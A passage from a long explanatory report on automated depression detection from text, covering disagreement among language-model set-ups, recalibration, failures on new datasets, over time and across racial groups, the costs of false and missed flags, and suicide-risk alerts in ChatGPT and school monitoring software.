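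The set-ups disagreed with the PHQ-8 on 24% of participants, more than they disagreed with each other, so they shared some of their disagreements with the questionnaire. Among participants with the same PHQ-8 total, they flagged talkative people more often. Among those below the questionnaire's cut-off, they also flagged people with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress more often. Neither association shows what the models were responding to, and some of the people flagged below the cut-off may have had depression that the questionnaire missed.

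### A repair with 40 labelled people

If most disagreement comes from scores that are too high or too low overall, a new cut-off should remove much of it. Lin repeatedly drew 40 participants at random, kept the set-ups with an AUC of at least 0.70 among them, and used the same 40 PHQ-8 totals to adjust each set-up. The other 149 participants served as the test. Three of the five adjustments compare with the original cut-off as follows:

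| Adjustment | Disagreement | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (cut-off of 10) | 40% | 61% | 83% | 67% |
| Subtract the average over-rating | 18% | 75% | 39% | 92% |
| Flag as many of the 40 as are positive | 20% | 75% | 56% | 84% |
| Keep at least 80% of the positives flagged | 27% | 68% | 78% | 68% |

Sensitivity and specificity are medians across set-ups, so they do not combine exactly into the accuracy. Matching the number of positives halved the disagreement and raised accuracy by 14 points. In the new interviews, accuracy rose from 59% to 75% and disagreement fell from 40% to 21%. Lin added this analysis after the locked repeat, so it is exploratory, but the results are close in both sets of interviews.

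A detector that never flags anyone would be right about 70% of the original participants, which makes the gain in accuracy less impressive. Such detectors would also agree with each other perfectly, so lower disagreement is not always an improvement. Subtracting the average over-rating made the set-ups agree more, but half of them then caught no more than 39% of the positives.

Two adjusted set-ups still gave different answers for about one participant in five, and using 80 labels worked no better than using 40. A new cut-off, like most forms of recalibration, does not change how each detector ranks participants, so it cannot resolve disagreements about who ranks highest. The adjustments also did not always work on the new interviews. Subtracting the over-rating measured in the original interviews cut the median share flagged from 51% to 23%, below the 34% who were positive. Cut-offs matched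 to the original share of positives came closer, flagging 37%.

Without labels, a developer has little basis for choosing a set-up. Internal consistency, the extent to which a set-up's eight symptom ratings rise and fall together, was high (median 0.91) but unrelated to the AUC. Agreement between different wordings correlated with the AUC (0.71), but in the new interviews, choosing each model's most stable set-up gave no better results than using the questionnaire's own wording with digit answers.

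### Voting and setting people aside

Another response to disagreement is to let many detectors vote. After the adjustment with 40 labels, the majority vote classified 78% of the test participants correctly, against 75% for a single set-up. Lin then excluded everyone on whom fewer than 80% of the set-ups agreed. Accuracy among the remaining 71% of participants was 86%.

Most of that improvement came from removing difficult cases. Single set-ups already correctly classified 83% of the participants who remained. People with depression were also more likely to be set aside. On average, 24 of the 45 remained, compared with 82 of the 104 people without depression. The majority vote flagged only 56% of those 24, so it still missed about ten people with depression on whom the set-ups largely agreed.

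Setting people aside could still be useful if somebody then assesses them. By these figures, the group would include about 43 people, roughly half of them positive, so interviewing them would be worthwhile. Without follow-up, 21 people who are positive would get no result. Lockfisch and colleagues found a similar limit with medical images. Requiring several models to agree made predictions more stable, but on chest X-rays the models still shared some errors, which voting could not reveal.

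### Larger models, other interviews and other labels

Larger models ranked people better in Lin's study, with a correlation of 0.82 between model size and median AUC. Their set-ups also varied less in how many people they flagged. But their specificity was no better, and their scores were no closer to the questionnaire's. Qwen2.5 14B had the best median AUC, 0.85, yet its set-ups flagged anywhere from 1% to 82% of participants. The largest model, gpt-oss 20B, had a median sensitivity of only 31%. Larger models seem to reduce disagreement mainly by improving accuracy. When Lockfisch and colleagues used a larger version of one image model, disagreement fell clearly on the two datasets where accuracy rose by more than four points, and hardly changed on the other three.

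All of Lin's models were small by current standards, because the interview licences required local processing, and they had to answer without reasoning first. Chen (2026), in *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought*, tested stronger models on the severity of depression in Reddit posts. Chen either let the model reason and then choose a severity level, or had it mark which PHQ-9 symptoms were present and applied a fixed counting rule. On one dataset, 50 of the 706 test posts had the label "severe":

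| Model | Method | Agreement with labels (0 is chance) | Severe posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | reasoning | 0.228 | 16 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | counting symptoms | 0.207 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | reasoning | 0.220 | 19 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | counting symptoms | 0.207 | 42 of 50 |

The two methods have almost the same overall agreement, but they would send very different numbers of people for urgent help. On a second dataset, running the same reasoning prompt again changed 105 of 706 labels for one of these models and 132 for the other, while overall agreement moved by only about 0.02. Repeating the symptom count changed far fewer labels, 21 and 29. The labels had four levels, so some of these changes would not affect a yes-or-no decision.

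Both of Lin's sets of interviews followed one laboratory's protocol, but *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and colleagues, 2026) used a different questionnaire and short recordings of 111 people in Scotland talking about daily life during lockdown. The depression scores of Phi-4 and Gemma-2-9B had a rank correlation of 0.84 with each other but only 0.56 and 0.48, respectively, with the questionnaire, so the models agreed more with each other than with the questionnaire, as in Lin's study. The two models gave similar scores but cited mostly different words from the transcripts, so one model's list of supporting words is weak evidence of why a person scored high.

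The PHQ-8 is also a self-report, not a diagnosis, which matters for Lin's accuracy figures, but two set-ups can disagree whatever the standard is. *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with structured clinical diagnoses for 555 people. Accuracy for depression ranged from 77% to 86%, when never flagging anyone would have given 85%. The paper does not report how often the models disagreed about a person, but its significance tests depend on that number and allow a rough estimate. By that estimate, DeepSeek, at 78% accuracy, and GPT-4.1 Mini, at 86%, gave different answers for between 14% and 22% of participants. The gap in their accuracy alone implies a minimum of only about 8%.

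Clinicians might disagree about the same transcripts just as often. Lin cites a 1971 study in which American and British psychiatrists reached different diagnoses after watching the same filmed interviews. Psychiatrists tried to reduce such disagreement with explicit criteria and structured questions. No clinicians rated the transcripts in Lin's study, so it cannot show whether switching language models changes more decisions than switching psychiatrists.

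## How detectors perform on new datasets, at later dates and for other groups

Lin's 880 set-ups gave different results on interviews that one laboratory had recorded with one protocol. In use, a detector will also process text from other clinics and websites, from later years, and from kinds of people who were rare in its training data. Any of these changes can lower its performance, and testing it on data from the original source will not measure the drop.

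### Two near-perfect detectors on other people's interviews

For the external tests in *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, Ishikawa and Duke chose two detectors with public code and published scores high enough that the problem might seem solved. One uses transcripts from CMDC, a set of Chinese interviews with 78 people. A Chinese language model turns each question and its answer into a list of numbers, logistic regression turns that list into a score, and the scores for all the questions are averaged to give the person's final score. In cross-validation that kept each person's answers together, Ishikawa and Duke got an F1 of about 0.95 and an AUC of about 0.98, close to the published results.

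They then ran the detector on four other datasets without retraining it or moving its cut-off of 0.5. MODMA and PDCH are also Chinese, while E-DAIC is in English and ANDROIDS in Italian. The PDCH labels depend on the cut-off on the Hamilton scale, so that dataset appears three times:

| Test data | People | Macro-F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MODMA | 36 | 0.265 | 0.672 |
| PDCH, depressed from 8 points | 62 | 0.127 | 0.564 |
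| PDCH, depressed from 17 points | 62 | 0.361 | 0.442 |
| PDCH, depressed from 24 points | 62 | 0.446 | 0.422 |
| E-DAIC | 275 | 0.238 | 0.579 |
| ANDROIDS | 116 | 0.420 | 0.468 |

Going by macro-F1, the detector seems to improve on PDCH as the definition of depression becomes stricter. There is a simpler explanation. Suppose a detector gives everyone the same label, and that label is right for a share f of them. As with the detector that always answers "depressed", the F1 is 2f / (1 + f) for that label and 0 for the other, so the average of the two is

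$$\text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{f}{1+f}$$

If the label is right for k people out of n, this equals k / (n + k). All three PDCH scores fit the formula exactly:

| Hamilton cut-off | Published macro-F1 | Patients below the cut-off (inferred) | Macro-F1 if all 62 get "not depressed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.127 | 9 | 9 / 71 = 0.127 |
| 17 | 0.361 | 35 | 35 / 97 = 0.361 |
| 24 | 0.446 | 50 | 50 / 112 = 0.446 |

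A higher cut-off moves patients out of the depressed group, so the group that grows from 9 to 35 to 50 must be the non-depressed one. The detector therefore seems to have labelled all 62 patients "not depressed", which gives it a sensitivity of zero under every definition. Its accuracy would rise from 15% to 81% across the three rows even though none of its labels changed.

On E-DAIC, whose interviewees spoke English, the detector apparently labelled everyone depressed, although with the same cut-off it seems to have labelled none of the Chinese psychiatric patients depressed. E-DAIC has 86 depressed people among 275, so labelling everyone depressed would give 86 / (275 + 86), or 0.238, which matches the published score. Labelling everyone "not depressed" would have given 0.407.

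This is an inference from the published figures, because Ishikawa and Duke do not report how many people the detector flagged. If the three PDCH scores had arisen in some other way, the chance that all of them would match a whole number of patients to three decimals would be roughly 1 in 400. There is a further hint in the MODMA results, where three different detectors in the audit have the same macro-F1 of 0.265 (13/49 to three decimals), although their AUCs are 0.672, 0.425 and 0.378. Detectors that rank people so differently would hardly ever tie on macro-F1 unless each of them had given all 36 people the same label.

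A detector that gives everyone the same label may still rank people usefully, in which case a new cut-off would fix it. Ishikawa and Duke see a limited ranking signal in the AUC of 0.672 on MODMA. But if 13 of the 36 people are in one group and 23 in the other, a detector that guessed would usually have an AUC between 0.30 and 0.70, so that signal could be luck. The three AUCs on PDCH are also within the range expected from guessing, which suggests that a new cut-off would not have helped much there.

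The audit's other detector combines sound and text from the Italian ANDROIDS interviews and has a macro-F1 of 0.955 on them. On CMDC's Chinese transcripts, the text part had an AUC of 0.288, so it gave the depressed person the lower score in about 71% of pairs of one depressed and one non-depressed person. That part uses a language model for Italian sentiment, so its failure on Chinese is weak evidence about text detectors in general, as Ishikawa and Duke stress. The sound part had a higher AUC on CMDC (0.768) but was close to chance on E-DAIC (0.518).

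Language cannot be the whole explanation, because the Chinese text detector failed on Chinese interviews too. The datasets also differ in how interviewers asked questions, who took part, how common depression is and what counts as depression. Because all of these change together, nobody can tell from the audit which one caused the failures.

### Moving between social media platforms

Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020), in *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, found that depression detectors performed substantially worse when moved from one platform to another. *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection* (2022) reports that fine-tuned BERT also degrades substantially on datasets it was not trained on, and that models that have to base their answers on PHQ-9 symptoms transfer better. One plausible reason is that descriptions of symptoms such as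 sleeplessness vary less between forums than habits and in-jokes do.

A more recent paper, *Comparative Analysis of Neural Network Architectures*, tests MentalBERT, a version of BERT pretrained on text from mental health forums. Its F1 was 0.918 on data like its training data and dropped consistently in tests across Reddit, Twitter and Facebook. These drops are smaller than the collapses in Ishikawa and Duke's audit or those of the DECK models that had classified 57 tweets perfectly, so a classifier is likely to perform worse on external data, but how much worse is hard to predict.

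Much of the research uses the same few sources, so most published detectors have had little testing on data from elsewhere. Ishikawa and Duke note that 73 of the 131 performance figures in Fisher and colleagues' review came from DAIC-WOZ or a dataset derived from it. Northeastern Global News' *Key biases in AI models used for detecting depression on social media* reports that, of the 47 social media studies Cao and colleagues reviewed, 32 used Twitter, the most common platform, and only eight combined data from several platforms. About 90% of the studies relied on English posts, mostly by users in the United States and Europe.

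### Words and events that change after training

A detector's weights stay fixed after training, but the way people use words changes. Someone who wrote about isolation in 2019 was probably lonely, whereas someone who wrote about it in April 2020 may just have been following a public health rule. A detector trained on the older posts would treat the word as equally strong evidence of depression in both years.

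Even a small shift of this kind matters when a detector is used to track depression in a population. In the earlier example of 10,000 adults, if new uses of a few words lowered the detector's specificity from 90% to 86%, false flags would rise from 943 to 1,320 and total flags from 1,456 to 1,833. A health agency that counted flags would see an apparent 26% rise in depression, although the number of depressed adults had not changed.

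*The Problem of Semantic Shift in Longitudinal Monitoring of Social Media* (Harrigian and Dredze, 2022) examines how changes in word usage during the pandemic affected estimates of depression. Harrigian and Dredze identified words whose typical context had changed between 2019 and 2020, then compared the estimated change in depression with and without these words in a detector's vocabulary. The choice of vocabulary altered the size of the estimated change and sometimes its direction. Two research groups could therefore publish opposite trends from the same posts, even if each group's detector did well on its own benchmark.

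Other changes in meaning are slower. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024) tracked "mental health" and "mental illness" in two large collections of text and concluded that both concepts had broadened and become more closely associated with problems and pathology. If "depressed" has broadened in the same way, a detector trained on old posts will give too much weight to casual uses of the word today. This is a guess, because the study covered only those two terms and a neutral one for comparison.

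There is also evidence that detectors can follow real changes over time. In *Robust language-based mental health assessments in time and space through social media*, Mangalik, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2023) scored about 1.2 billion tweets by 2 million Americans from 2019 and 2020, then averaged the scores by county and week. Nationally, the depression scores correlated at 0.39 with the sadness people reported in Gallup's weekly surveys, and the anxiety scores at 0.68 with reported worry. The comparison covers 22 weeks, so if the weeks are independent, the true correlation for depression could lie anywhere from about 0 to 0.7, although a weaker association also appeared across 132 counties.

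Averaging over millions of users doesn't remove an error that affects all of them in the same week, such as one caused by a word suddenly gaining a new use. Mangalik and colleagues also warn that Twitter's content and data sharing changed noticeably after its sale, so anyone who applies their method to later posts would have to validate it again.

### The same people, six years later

Harrigian and Dredze (2022), in *Then and Now*, tested the ageing of detectors directly. They went back to CLPsych, the Twitter dataset of people who had announced a diagnosis of depression and matched controls, and collected what the same people had tweeted up to 2021. They could trace 444 of the 477 people in the depression group but only 172 of the 872 controls. They then trained a simple word-based detector on each of three periods and tested it on all three, always on people absent from its training data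 and with 250 posts per person. The table gives the average AUC over 1,000 random splits:

| Trained on tweets from | Tested on 2012–2015 | Tested on 2015–2018 | Tested on 2018–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2015 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 2015–2018 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| 2018–2021 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The oldest detector scored 0.69 on the newest tweets, about the same as a detector trained on tweets from that period (0.68). This suggests that six years of change in language had almost no effect on its performance.

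But the labels had not changed either, so someone who announced a diagnosis in 2014 still counted as depressed in 2021. To check whether this was reasonable, one of the researchers read up to 30 of each person's tweets, choosing those that had raised the detector's score the most, and looked for signs of depression. In the depression group, the share of people who showed at least some evidence fell from 76% (164 of 215) in the first period to 46% (49 of 107) in the second and 39% (31 of 79) in the third, while the AUC hardly changed. Two other annotators agreed with these judgements only moderately, and some people may have been depressed without showing it in those tweets.

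Harrigian and Dredze suspect that the detectors were partly recognising a type of person. In all three periods, members of the depression group tended to overshare, tweeting about sex, drugs and family conflict, and to pick fights with other users. People who discuss such things in public are probably also more willing to announce a diagnosis. A detector that has learned to recognise such people will keep flagging them for years, even after they recover, and will miss depressed people who are more private.

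The depression group contained unusually many fan accounts for singers such as Harry Styles and Demi Lovato, and the control group unusually many daily horoscopes. Harrigian and Dredze filtered out these tweets before they calculated the AUCs. A developer who had not noticed them would have got a better benchmark score, but the detector would have depended on which celebrities were popular in 2013.

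In *Qualitative Analysis of Depression Models by Demographics*, Aguirre and Dredze compared what different demographic groups post about. They found that detector errors were correlated with topics tied to a particular time and with topics specific to a group.

### Depression and the word "I" among Black and White Facebook users

The best-known marker of depression in language is frequent use of "I", "me" and "my". In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) asked whether this marker holds for Black as well as White Americans. They recruited people who filled in the PHQ-9, stated their race and shared their Facebook posts, then matched the two groups to be equal in size and similar in age and gender. The final sample had 868 people, 76% of them women.

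White participants with higher PHQ-9 totals used "I" more, but the researchers found no such relationship among Black participants. Black participants used "I" more than White participants overall, and their use varied about as much from person to person, so a lack of variation does not explain the missing relationship. The researchers also grouped words into topics and found 23 negative topics associated with depression in the whole sample. Five of these, including self-criticism, worthlessness and despair, were associated with depression only among White participants.

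Rai and colleagues then trained one model on the White participants' posts and another on a similar amount of text by the Black participants, and tested each on both groups. These are the correlations between predicted and actual PHQ-9 totals, for models based on words, word categories and topics:

| Trained on | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants' posts | 0.392 | 0.132 |
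| Black participants' posts | 0.204 | 0.126 |

The model trained on White participants accounted for 15% of the variation in White participants' totals and less than 2% of the variation in Black participants' totals (the squared correlations). With about 434 people per group, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Models built on BERT's representations of the text showed the same pattern. The one trained on White participants had correlations of 0.347 for White participants and 0.104 for Black participants.

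The model trained on Black participants' posts performed poorly for Black participants, with a correlation of 0.126, no better than that of the other model. It did somewhat better on White participants, though that difference could be chance. This suggests that under-representation in the training data was not the main problem. Collecting more posts by Black users may still help, since a few hundred people is a small training set, but these results give little reason to expect that it would be enough.

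Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in features they did not examine, such as tone of voice. De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, argues that the result may instead be due to the public setting of Facebook posts. People who face racism as well as the stigma of mental illness have more reason to keep their distress for private conversations. He adds that BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia, and that newer models, trained on far more varied text, may work better on Black users' posts.

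De Freitas's objection about the setting seems strong, because Rai and colleagues had no private messages or speech to compare. They also matched the groups only on age and gender, so the groups could still have differed in income or in what they use Facebook for. But a detector that reads public posts would miss these people whatever the reason for their silence. Newer models may not close the gap either, since De Freitas himself notes that many apps respond less appropriately to vague expressions of distress than to explicit ones.

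### Other evidence on race, gender and age

The Facebook study built on *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media*, in which Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze examined CLPsych and a larger Twitter dataset that includes part of it. White people and women were over-represented in both, even after allowing for how common depression is in each group. The training part of CLPsych had no Hispanic or Latino men. Detectors did worse for under-represented groups, and differences in group size could not fully explain this. Twitter does not record race, so the researchers inferred it from the wording of tweets, using software that was right about 82% of the time, and kept only the users with the highest-confidence predictions. This excluded people whose writing is less typical of their group, which could have made the groups look more different than they are.

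It is hard to say what a representative dataset would contain, because estimates of how depression rates differ between racial groups conflict. Of two large American surveys that Aguirre and colleagues used, one found no significant difference, and the other found depression about 1.25 times as common among White adults. Amir and colleagues, whose work they cite, had applied detectors to social media and found higher rates among Black and Hispanic people. The surveys may miss cases, or the detectors may wrongly flag more people in those groups. Such errors could occur if the detectors treat "I" as a sign of depression and Black users write it more often whether or not they are depressed.

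*Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (2025) reports a 14-percentage-point difference in sensitivity between women and men for neural networks trained on numerical representations of text. Results were lower for African American and Hispanic participants than for White participants on every measure. Prompted large language models performed better overall and had more similar error rates for women and men, so the choice of model may matter as much as the training data.

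Studies of age often have too few people. *A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection* (2026), which analyses speech rather than text, found similar results for three age groups after allowing for variation between runs. When it divided people by both age and gender, its detector seemed to favour men up to the age of 50 and older women, a pattern hidden when looking at age alone. But only six women were aged 30 or under, and the paper warns that such differences may come from poor statistics.

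### How an average hides a failing group

A benchmark's overall score gives each group a weight in proportion to its size, so a serious failure in a small group barely shows. Take an invented test on 1,000 people, of whom 800 belong to group A and 200 to group B. In both groups 20% are depressed, and the detector's specificity is 90%:

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed people | 160 | 40 | 200 |
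| Flagged correctly | 136 | 16 | 152 |
| Sensitivity | 85% | 40% | 76% |
| Accuracy | 89% | 80% | 87.2% |

The detector misses 60% of the depressed people in group B. If it worked as well for them as for group A, its overall accuracy would be 89%, which is 1.8 points higher. Published detectors often differ by that much, and the difference is usually meaningless, so a developer who saw only the last column would have no reason to investigate.

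The AUC can hide even more, because it compares people across groups as well as within them. Depression is about 1.9 times as common among American women as among men, according to one of the surveys that Aguirre and colleagues used. Suppose that 8.1% of adults are depressed, half of all adults are women, and a program gives every woman a score of 1 and every man a score of 0. Women make up 65% of the depressed people and 49% of the others, so the program's AUC is 0.58. Its AUC is only 0.5 within each gender, because it can't distinguish depressed people from others of the same gender. CLPsych prevents this problem by using controls of similar age and gender, but in a dataset with randomly drawn controls, a detector can raise its AUC by recognising women's writing.

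Reporting results for each group separately exposes both problems if the groups are big enough. With 40 depressed people in group B, a sensitivity of 40% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, which is precise enough to show that something is wrong. If the group had only six depressed people, one changed prediction would move the sensitivity by 17 points.

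## What follows from missed and false detections

How much harm a missed case or a false flag does depends on what a flag triggers. Take the woman who wrote about lying awake till four, whose PHQ-9 total was 14, and a student without depression who has written an essay on mental health. Suppose that a detector misses the woman and flags the student. The consequences vary with the use:

| What a flag triggers | The woman (missed) | The student (wrongly flagged) |
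|---|---|---|
| A message with helpline numbers | Sees no message, but can still look for help | Sees an irrelevant message |
| Review by a member of staff | Nobody reads her post | A stranger reads private writing, then probably closes the case |
| A call to a parent or the police | Nobody checks on her | Faces a family row, a police visit or a forced assessment |
| Referral to a clinician | Gets no appointment | Has an unnecessary appointment, and perhaps a wrong diagnosis |
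| A decision about work or insurance | Is treated like anyone else | May lose a job offer or pay more for cover |

When an employer or insurer counts depression against people, the woman is better off if the detector misses her. A correct flag could harm her as much as the false flag harms the student, so a more sensitive detector would be worse for depressed people in this use.

In the other uses, a missed case can also do harm if the woman or her doctor takes the lack of a flag as a sign that she is well. For most people that inference would be sound, since only 0.7% of the unflagged people in the earlier example of 10,000 adults were depressed. But someone who has barely slept for three weeks and sees no point in anything is much more likely to be depressed than the average adult. If her chance of being depressed is 50% before the test, a negative result from the same detector lowers it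 to 10%. If the detector catches only half of the people who describe depression as indirectly as she does, a negative result lowers it to 36%.

### The cost of reviewing 1,456 flags

If a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each of the 1,456 flags in that example, the reviews take 364 hours, or about nine weeks of full-time work. The reviewer spends about 236 of those hours on the 943 people who are not depressed. The 57 depressed people the detector missed receive no follow-up.

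Reviewing everybody would take 2,500 hours, or 4.4 hours for each depressed person found. Reviewing only the people the detector flags cuts that to 43 minutes. Finding the 57 depressed people it misses would take about 37 hours each, because reviewers would have to go through all 8,544 unflagged people.

Reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose they are as accurate as the PHQ-9 was in its original study, with a sensitivity and specificity of 88%, and their mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. They would dismiss 830 of the 943 false flags, but also about 62 of the 513 correct ones. The number of depressed people without follow-up would then rise from 57 to 119. Reviewers would probably remove fewer false flags than this, since they read the same text as the detector and an ambiguous joke may mislead both.

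Alarm fatigue could add to the missed cases. Hospital staff develop it when they hear so many false alarms that they start to respond slowly or not at all. Nearly two out of three flags in the example are false, so a reviewer who closes each case after a glance will usually be right. A manager may therefore not notice the habit until someone comes to harm.

### Clinicians, questionnaires and the benefit of finding more cases

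Without a detector, many depressed people go unnoticed. *Exploring the Utility of Community-Generated Social Media Content for Detecting Depression* (Ricard, Marsch and colleagues, 2018) cites research in which doctors other than psychiatrists diagnosed depression in fewer than half of their patients who had it, even over five years. At that rate, doctors would recognise fewer than 285 of the 570 depressed people in the example, even if all of them saw a doctor regularly, while the detector flags 513.

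Ricard and colleagues also hope social media could reach people on low incomes and minorities who have no diagnosis or treatment. Rai and colleagues' results for Black Facebook users make that less likely, at least for detectors that read public posts.

Finding more cases is useful only if people get better as a result. The closest evidence comes from screening with questionnaires, and national guideline bodies disagree about whether to recommend such screening. In 2023, the US Preventive Services Task Force repeated its recommendation to screen all adults for depression, but found too little evidence to recommend for or against screening them for suicide risk. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care advised against routine depression screening of adults in 2013, and the UK National Screening Committee does not recommend it either.

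The disagreement is partly about which trials count as evidence. In many of the trials behind the American advice, the clinics that screened patients also gave them extra support. These patients did better on average, but the support may explain some or all of the improvement. Critics of screening want trials in which both groups have access to the same treatment and only one group is screened.

The bodies also weigh false positives differently. The Canadian task force gave weight to the risk that people without depression would be diagnosed with it and treated for it, while the American one judged the harms of screening to be small. There is little direct evidence on those harms, so the disagreement is largely about what to do when such evidence is lacking.

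False positives are most likely near the cut-off. Ricard and colleagues describe PHQ-8 totals from 10 to 14 as a "gray zone" that includes some people without major depression, and in their study they counted only people with totals of 15 or more as depressed. The woman's total of 14 is from the nine-question version, but it would put her in much the same position. A clinician might conclude that she has major depression, or that she is going through a bad month. A careful assessment can settle which is true, but the question stays open if she is given a prescription based on the flag alone.

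Even the American recommendation gives limited support to detectors. Patients who fill in a questionnaire at a clinic know that they are being screened, and a clinician is there to discuss the result. Someone whose posts go through a detector may not know about the screening and may have no clinician to discuss the result with.

### Suicide-risk detection in ChatGPT

The largest deployments look for suicide risk rather than depression. Many depressed people have no suicidal thoughts, and some people at risk of suicide are not depressed, so performance on one task is only indirect evidence of performance on the other. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says it did not add depression as a separate target when it extended its safety work to psychosis and mania, because its work on suicide and self-harm already covered the most acute cases.

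OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The company says these conversations are hard to detect and measure, and its estimates may change substantially. It also says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of these conversations.

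Among a million users, 0.15% is 1,500 people. A classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, far higher than the example depression detector's, would flag 1,350 of them and miss 150. It would also flag 9,985 other people, so about seven out of eight flags would be wrong. Raising specificity to 99.9% would reduce the false flags to about 1,000, and a small majority of flags would then be correct.

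ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026. At that scale, the classifier with 99% specificity would produce about 11 million flags a week, and reviewing each for 15 minutes would require about 70,000 full-time staff. For most users, the affordable response is automatic, such as a message with a helpline number. Sending that message to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, but missing a person in danger matters more because they may be talking to nobody else.

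Novikova and Shkaruta (2022) found that a depression detector's score often fell when they added a plain statement of suicidal intent. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges a similar fault in ChatGPT, which sometimes failed to block harmful content, usually because a classifier underestimated its severity. It adds that safeguards could weaken over long conversations. OpenAI said at the time that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

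A flag can have larger consequences for teenagers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), if the software detects a possible risk of self-harm on an account linked to a parent's, a small team reviews the situation and contacts the parent if it sees signs of acute distress. OpenAI accepts that some alerts will be false and considers sending them better than staying silent. It was also working out when to contact emergency services, for example if a teenager's life was in danger and it could not reach a parent.

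Testers at Common Sense Media, an American non-profit organisation, found missing alerts to be the more common problem. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which the organisation updated in October 2026, reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's and received no alerts. They received alerts only on accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. After OpenAI launched a mode for teenagers in August 2026, the chatbot also left out more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that the testers thought warranted. The institute warns that the product could give parents false confidence, since a parent who has linked the accounts may take the absence of alerts as a sign that nothing is wrong.

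Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of the 450 prompts warranted a crisis resource, and that the testers received two alerts. The ratio of 2 to 251, or 0.8%, would be a misleading measure of sensitivity because many prompts came from the same accounts, one alert can cover a whole conversation, and a message that warrants a helpline number may not warrant alerting a parent.

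OpenAI disputes the results. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes a spokesperson as saying that linking two accounts can take hours and that most of the testing may have finished before the controls were active. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that none produced a timely alert.

A delay in linking could explain why a new account triggered no alerts. It would not explain the other missing alerts. Tech Times UK reports that neither of the two alerts sent was followed by another, even though the sensitive conversations continued. OpenAI might have reasons not to alert a parent repeatedly. The missing alerts are reasonably well documented, but an outside test cannot show whether the classifier missed the messages or a human reviewer decided against an alert. Because the accounts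 belonged to testers, the test also does not establish that any real teenager was harmed.

eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens* notes that the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's software had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm content, but that the conversations continued. OpenAI denies responsibility. If the allegation is correct, the software detected the danger but the flags did not trigger enough of a response, and higher sensitivity would not have fixed that.

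### Monitoring software in schools

Thousands of American school districts use software such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert to search what students write on school accounts and devices for signs of self-harm, suicide, bullying and violence. The software is not meant to diagnose depression, but a student who writes about depression may well trigger an alert.

O'Daffer and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, examined the websites of 14 companies that sell school-based online surveillance services. Ten described using AI to flag students' activity, but only six mentioned a team of people who check the flags. Twelve monitored students around the clock. Two offered a crisis service whose staff could contact the police at their own discretion.

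The best public figures on false alarms come from Lawrence, Kansas. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press report, analyses records of more than 1,200 Gaggle alerts there over ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 that came from homework. The remaining share, just over a third, is close to the 35% precision in the example of 10,000 adults. The comparison is loose because the alerts also covered violence and nudity, and "non-issue" was an official's opinion. The records also cannot show how many students in danger the software missed.

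One former student said that Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because the essay contained the words "mental health". If she is right about the cause, the software made the same mistake as a detector that treats any discussion of mental health as a sign of illness.

In a school district in Vancouver, Washington, alerts concerned nearly 2,200 students in a year, about 10% of enrolment, according to Value The Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. At the district's arts school, the share was about one in four. The principal's office there called in a student who had written a short story with a mildly violent scene. Art students may write more dark fiction, but nobody seems to have checked whether that explains the difference. A counsellor in the district defended even false alarms because they give her a reason to meet students she does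 not know, which could help a student who needs someone to talk to.

Other alerts lead to the police or a hospital. In Polk County, Florida, officers told the school board that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years had led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations (about one for every seven alerts). State law allows involuntary hospitalisation if a person poses a risk to themselves or others. The figure does not show how many of the 72 students were in danger. Some may be alive because of an alert. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told the AP that many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging.

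The clearest documented harm in Lurye's report followed an alert about violence rather than depression. In 2023 a 13-year-old in Tennessee made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans in a chat with classmates, and Gaggle flagged it. Police arrested her the same morning, and a court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Her parents' lawsuit alleges that officers interrogated and strip-searched her. Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had misused the product and should have treated the joke as a "teachable moment". The software did pick up violent words, but the arrest depended on people who knew the context and a law that left them little room to consider it.

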